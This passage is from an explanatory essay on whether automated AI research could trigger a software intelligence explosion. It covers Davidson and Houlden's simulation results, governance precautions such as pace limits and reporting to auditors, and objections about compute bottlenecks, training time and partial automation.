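Such a high p is hard to believe for ASARA. It implies that multiplying research labour by 900 would immediately make progress more than 10,000 times as fast, whereas a p of 0.3 implies about 8 times. But the choice of p affects how much warning people would get. With a low p, most of the speed-up comes when AI takes over the research, while with a high p, progress could keep accelerating for many months afterwards.

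### Results

The simulation measures software progress, but Davidson and Houlden report the results in years of overall AI progress. They assume that compute and software each supplied half of recent progress. With a fixed stock of chips, all progress must come from software, so three years of overall progress require six years of software progress at the recent rate. To achieve this in one year, software must improve at six times the recent rate on average.

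They find about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in at least ten. The table gives the unrounded results, although they trust only the first digit. For comparison, the table also shows how often the initial speed-up alone would reach these thresholds if the pace then stayed constant.

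| Progress achieved | Average speed-up of software needed | Chance from a constant initial speed-up | Simulation's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years in 1 year | 6 times | 60% | 57% |
| 10 years in 1 year | 20 times | 17% | 18% |
| 3 years in 4 months | 18 times | 21% | 41% |
| 10 years in 4 months | 60 times | 0% | 12% |

Over a full year, the feedback loop barely changes the odds. This is partly a coincidence, because progress accelerates in some runs but slows down or reaches limits in others. Acceleration matters much more over short periods. It roughly doubles the chance of three years' progress in four months, and no run makes ten years' progress in four months without it. The headline 60% depends mainly on the estimate of the initial speed-up, so better evidence about r would do less to settle it than one might expect.

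AI took three years to progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, and about three more to reach OpenAI's reasoning model o3. If three years of such progress happened in one year after ASARA, it would start from AI that already matches human experts at AI research. Davidson and Houlden also describe a larger jump of six years' progress, using Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of its effects. In that scenario, a company could go from 30,000 expert-level AIs that think 30 times as fast as people to 30 million much more capable ones that think 120 times as fast.

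*AI 2027* forecasts faster progress, with a median of eight months from the superhuman coder to an AI researcher far beyond any human. Davidson and Houlden equate that advance to about six years of progress. They estimate that their simulation gives roughly a 20% chance of an explosion faster than *AI 2027*'s median. They think 30 years of progress in one year would require a major new approach to AI, because without one it would take about 30 orders of magnitude of improvement.

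### A gradual build-up to ASARA

The main simulation starts with the full initial speed-up, as if ASARA arrived all at once. In a variant, Davidson and Houlden start before ASARA, with AI adding 10% to the pace of software progress, and the boost grows steadily to its full size over five years.

The chance of fitting three years of progress into one year is 59% in this variant, close to the main result, and the chance of fitting in ten years rises to 32%. Extreme outcomes become more likely despite the slower start because Davidson and Houlden also changed two other inputs. They raised the median r from 1.2 back to 1.7 because the variant simulates progress before ASARA directly, so r no longer needs to be cut to account for it. They also raised the median distance to effective limits from 11 to 14 orders of magnitude, since software starts out less advanced.

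They think these more favourable inputs probably explain the increase, so the variant doesn't isolate the effect of a gradual build-up. It does suggest that the main result doesn't depend on ASARA arriving suddenly. In the variant, some of the fast progress can also happen while people are still doing part of the research.

### What the simulation leaves out

Davidson and Houlden call the model "a back-of-the-envelope calculation". They represent AI's research ability as a single number and do not model how AI would improve software, for example by designing algorithms or producing training data. They also assume smooth trends, so they expect to underestimate the chance of extremes in either direction. A breakthrough could make progress much faster than in any of their runs, or current methods could stop working soon after ASARA.

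The steady fall in r is another guess. Returns could fall sharply early on if further improvements need enormous experiments, or stay high until software is very close to its limits. Davidson and Houlden also assume that each doubling of effective compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it) will keep improving AI as much as it has in recent years.

In the simulation, the company never pauses to understand what its AIs have done, test them for safety or get legal advice. Any such pause would slow progress. The simulation also holds compute fixed, which makes its results conservative. AI could also help design and build chips. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of accelerating progress at about 50% from software alone, 75% with better chip designs as well, and 90% if AI and robots also expand chip production. These figures leave out regulation and other human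 constraints. Chip improvements would also raise the ceiling on progress. Forethought estimates that better chips could add about six orders of magnitude of effective compute and that producing more of them could add at least five.

### Precautions

At eight times the recent pace, a six-month safety review would span four years' worth of software progress. This is why most proposals call for companies to prepare before ASARA arrives. Davidson, in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, recommends that companies watch for early warning signs by tracking whether software progress is accelerating, testing whether AI can complete difficult research tasks alone, and using surveys and randomised trials to measure how much AI helps their staff. Davidson wants protections such as outside oversight and strong information security in place by the time these signs appear.

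A company could also set a maximum pace, for example five times the recent one, and commit not to exceed it without additional safeguards. It would have to specify what the limit measures. About two-thirds of Davidson and Houlden's range for the initial speed-up would immediately exceed a fivefold limit on software progress, compared with about 40% for a limit on overall progress on fixed compute. In either case, the company might need its safeguards ready when it starts using ASARA, or it could start with a smaller AI workforce to stay under the limit.

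Outsiders can't check such a commitment unless they know what happens inside the company. Chan and colleagues argue that existing reporting rules either cover internal AI research poorly or fail to specify what companies must measure. They want governments to consider requiring standard reports, to officials and independent auditors, on

- how far compute, data and slow experiments hold back progress;
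- what fraction of research contributions comes from AI, and how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient;
- how the company supervises its AI researchers, how it decides to give them wider use, and what incidents have occurred.

The first group could show whether an explosion is likely, which would help replace some of the guesses in the simulation. The second would help detect an explosion as it begins. Chan and colleagues also suggest that independent evaluators could test AI systems before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants. They think the strongest requirements should apply to companies whose AI is at the frontier of research ability or above a set level of it.

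Beyond reporting, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could limit how much capabilities may increase within a given period, or prepare ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. Because competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, they also want tools that would let rivals verify that everyone is keeping to an agreed pace. In 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. According to the newsletter The Attack Surface, Anthropic and OpenAI formally endorsed it. Chan and colleagues warn, however, that a government could abuse a badly designed mechanism for slowing research by holding back every company except a favoured one.

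## Objections: scarce compute, slow training and tasks that resist automation

Davidson and Houlden's simulation assumes that extra research labour can always make up for some of the missing compute. Many critics reject this assumption. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Davidson calls their objection the best one to a software intelligence explosion.

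### Scarce compute

Researchers can rarely tell in advance whether a change to a training method will work, so they have to test it, which uses compute. Once a company has enough AI researchers to plan and analyse every experiment its chips can run, adding more of them may help very little. Ideas also get harder to find, so each improvement needs more experiments than the last, and progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow down.

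Davidson makes the objection precise with a formula that economists use for production from two inputs:

Y = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is research labour, and all three equal 1 today. The equal weights are an assumption. ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. As ρ approaches 0, the formula turns into the simulation's rule, in which the two inputs multiply and progress has no maximum speed. If ρ is negative, progress has a maximum speed.

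1. Hold K at 1 and let L grow without limit. Because ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks to zero.
2. The formula then reduces to Y = (½)^(1/ρ), which is the same as 2^(−1/ρ).
3. At ρ = −0.2, this is 2^5, or 32.

Even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers, progress would therefore be only about 30 times as fast as today. The table compares this ceiling with the gain from the 900-fold increase in labour that defines ASARA. The comparison ignores duplicated work.

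| ρ | Speed-up from 900 times the labour | Speed-up from unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | No limit |
| −0.15 | 13 | 102 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 2.0 | 2 |

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett raised this objection in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, which Davidson quotes. They knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research, so they looked at other industries. A study of American manufacturing implies a ρ of about −0.4 for labour and machinery. Erdil and Barnett concluded that at this value, any acceleration from software alone would fade before efficiency had improved tenfold. Fitting three years of AI progress into one year on fixed chips takes a sixfold speed-up of software, but the table shows that the ceiling at −0.4 is slightly below six.

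#### What AI companies' spending shows

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to replace the factory data with data on AI research. They studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute can easily replace researchers, the companies should have bought far more compute per researcher, whereas the ratio should hardly have changed if research needs the two in fixed proportions.

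They measure the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Since σ = 1/(1 − ρ), a σ below 1 means a negative ρ and therefore a ceiling on progress.

Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations to estimate σ at 2.58, which would mean there is no ceiling. They also tried a second model, in which researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. Those runs have grown so quickly that each experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, even though compute has become cheaper. With this model, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

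The same observations therefore support both sides, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow along with frontier models. Better data might help settle this, since Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this comes close to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which is a weak basis for the second estimate. The ratio is also in doubt, because *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%.

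#### Algorithms that need scale

The history of algorithms gives some support to the view that experiments must be large. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) distinguishes algorithms that help at any scale from those that help only with a lot of compute. Josephson's team added three of the first kind to a scaled-down GPT-2, and together they were worth a 3.5-fold increase in compute. The transformer, an algorithm of the second kind used in almost all modern language models, is worth a 10- to 50-fold increase or more at large scale. Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of past gains to algorithms that depend on compute. However, the team took its figures for large models from other work and did not test its classification at several scales.

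Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, did run such tests. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design, in models of up to 29 million parameters. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy performance target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimate a 352-fold advantage for early transformers. The switch to transformers and a better rule for balancing model size against training data together account for 88% of the efficiency gain they could reconstruct, counted in doublings. The extrapolation goes far beyond the size of the models tested, and the exact figures depend on how well LSTMs would have scaled if researchers had kept tuning them. The study also leaves out gains from reinforcement learning and most gains from better data.

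If much of past progress came from using the same algorithms at larger scales, a company with a fixed number of chips would lose that source of progress. Davidson and Houlden already reduce r for roughly this reason. The company could also fail to discover the next transformer, because it might look useless in small experiments. But a company with ASARA would presumably have frontier-scale compute already, so it could benefit fully from such an algorithm as soon as it found one.

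#### Replies to the compute objection

Davidson's most important reply is that research needs experiments, and better software can reduce the compute each experiment takes. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Software then doubles both inputs, K and L, which doubles Y in the formula whatever the value of ρ, so the ceiling in the table no longer applies.

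This reply also weakens the best evidence against a bottleneck. It implies that the cost of an experiment fell faster than the price of compute, so companies responded less strongly to falling costs than Whitfill and Wu's first model suggests. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every eight months, that model's estimate of σ drops from 2.58 to 0.89, just below 1.

Sceptics can answer that only near-frontier experiments matter, and that companies use better algorithms to make frontier models more capable, not smaller. Davidson thinks this objection would have predicted a slowdown over the past decade. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments fell, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. Josephson replies that the "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, which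 may be enough to reveal most algorithms that depend on scale. That seems plausible, but it also supports Davidson's case, because a frontier company with a fixed number of chips could still run a great many experiments of that size.

Davidson also doubts that estimates from factories apply to AI research. Those estimates typically cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas ASARA would change it 900-fold. The estimates measure the effect of adding workers, but automated researchers could also become smarter and faster. They might design better experiments, stop failing ones early and extrapolate from small runs. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. Estimates of ρ also tend to be closer to 0 over longer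 periods, perhaps because firms reorganise production around whatever is abundant. Automated researchers that think quickly might reorganise their work this way in weeks.

Another criticism, from a reader of Davidson's essay, is that the formula treats labour and compute alike, so it also limits how much extra compute can help a fixed number of researchers. If today's AI companies had only an abacus, the same reasoning would predict that modern chips could make their progress just a few times faster. That prediction is absurd, which shows that the ceiling depends heavily on the assumption that labour and compute are in balance today.

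Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which would mean that scarce compute matters little at first and a lot later. The formula mostly supports this. ASARA's 900-fold increase in labour makes progress 30 times as fast at ρ = 0 and 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2, still above the simulation's median initial speed-up of 8. With 100,000 times the labour, the gap is much larger, with progress 316 times as fast at ρ = 0 and 20 times as fast at ρ = −0.2. Davidson estimates a 10% to 40% chance that training efficiency improves by at least five orders of magnitude within a year on fixed hardware.

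Even if software multiplies both experiments and researchers, progress may not increase as quickly. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) points out that extra resources help only if researchers can divide the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. The simulation's low parallel-labour exponent partly accounts for this.

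### Slow training

Training a frontier model takes months. If every improvement had to wait for a new model, a company could complete only a few rounds of the feedback loop each year, however many researchers it had. Eth and Davidson respond in the 2025 Forethought paper that a company can use part of every efficiency gain to shorten training.

Suppose that training takes four months and that each new model makes training four times as efficient, a gain of two doublings. A company could use one doubling to train a more capable model and the other to halve the training time. Successive training runs would take four months, two months, one month and so on. Each model would improve less than if the whole gain had gone into capability, but new models would arrive faster. Some improvements, such as better tools around a model, need no new training run.

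When Davidson and Houlden required the company in their simulation to retrain its AI, the results barely changed. But Eth and Davidson's answer works only as long as training times can keep falling.

#### Generation time and infinite growth

The usual equations treat progress as continuous, as if AI benefited from each tiny improvement immediately. Ord instead counts separate rounds of AI improving AI, and calls the length of a round the generation time. Each round adds a finite amount of progress, so progress can become infinite by some date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit in before then.

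For example, suppose the first round takes six months. If each round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into 12 months, and progress becomes infinite even if each round adds only the same small amount. If the rounds instead take 6, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.2 months, and so on (six months divided by the number of the round), the total time grows without limit. Ten rounds take about 18 months and 100 rounds take about 31. Only finitely many rounds are finished by any given date, so progress by that date is finite however much each round adds.

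Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some rounds can be very short, since an AI can redesign the tools around itself in seconds, but those gains would probably run out quickly if the model stayed the same. Ord considers it plausible that growth would speed up while the generation time falls, continue at a fast exponential rate once the generation time reaches its minimum, and then level off.

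This argument refutes the toy model's prediction of infinite progress by the end of the eighth month. More generally, it shows that an r above 1 does not imply a vertical asymptote. Acceleration remains possible, since Ord's own model allows growth faster than exponential for a time. The argument also does not undermine most of Davidson and Houlden's results, because their simulation already has a ceiling, with r falling to zero at the effective limits.

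A minimum generation time could still rule out the fastest scenarios. Suppose each generation takes at least a month and all improvements wait for the next one. Three years of AI progress in one year would take 24 doublings of software, or two per generation, which seems possible. Ten years of progress in four months would take 80 doublings, or 20 per generation, which means software would have to improve a million-fold every month.

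Ord points out that the models describe growing efficiency, not growing intelligence. This also weakens the more dramatic forecasts, because even unlimited efficiency might not make AI good at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and performance on other tasks might stop improving. Similarly, an infinite time horizon on METR's tests would mean only that AI was perfectly reliable at the kind of task they contain. Ord suggests that governments could require companies to report their generation times, which would show how much the loop is shortening.

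### Hard tasks and partial automation

ASARA has to do every research task, and some tasks may resist automation for a long time, which is an objection to expecting ASARA soon. Research could still speed up without it, but the remaining human work would limit the gain. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people took as long as before on the other 10%, research would go at most ten times as fast.

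Even partial automation might be enough for progress to keep accelerating. Suppose that, in the simulation's equations, AI does a share f of research labour and can partly make up for scarce human labour. Each doubling of software then raises research labour by only a fraction f of a doubling, so progress accelerates if f × r is above 1. AI would have to do about 83% of the work if r is 1.2, but only 28% if r is 3.6. If r is below 1, even full automation would not be enough.

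Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the loop is to sustaining itself, using three quantities:

- The return to research, which is about 1 if algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year.
- The gain in AI capability from better algorithms. A 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.
- The gain in research productivity from each extra point on that index.

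Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of the three is above 1, so each point must raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point currently raises it by roughly 9%, about 60% of what is needed, and think this figure has been rising.

The threshold is very uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency improves 10-fold a year, as Ho estimates, rather than 3-fold, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the current figure. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now more than tripling each year, the threshold is above 15%.

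An acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose training has two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI improves one of them until it needs almost no compute. Training overall becomes only about twice as efficient, and further progress depends on the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing models run faster, and less with new model designs. Claude's 52-fold speed-up of training code is easy to check, so it may be weak evidence of how quickly AI could find the next transformer. In a METR note about the paper, two of its co-authors write that the evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks is not overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

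*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models AI research together with the rest of the economy. In the model, discoveries in one field make research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. Ord's argument gives reason to doubt that growth would become infinite, but the result suggests that a little automation in other fields could help keep growth accelerating. The result still holds when there are tasks that AI can't yet do, if automation spreads fast enough. Because higher output pays for more research in the model, the result doesn't show that software could produce such growth with a fixed supply of chips.

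These models make ASARA less useful as a single threshold. Acceleration could begin before AI can do every research task, or it might not begin even then if returns are low or compute is too scarce.

Finally, a closed laboratory gets little feedback from the outside world. AI researchers can test a new algorithm in a data centre, but not how patients respond to a drug or whether customers like a product. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms while many economically useful abilities lag behind for lack of data. The feedback loop needs only the narrow abilities, so this lag would not prevent a software intelligence explosion. It would limit what the resulting AI could do at first, although the AI could also improve at much of mathematics and programming, where results are easy to check.
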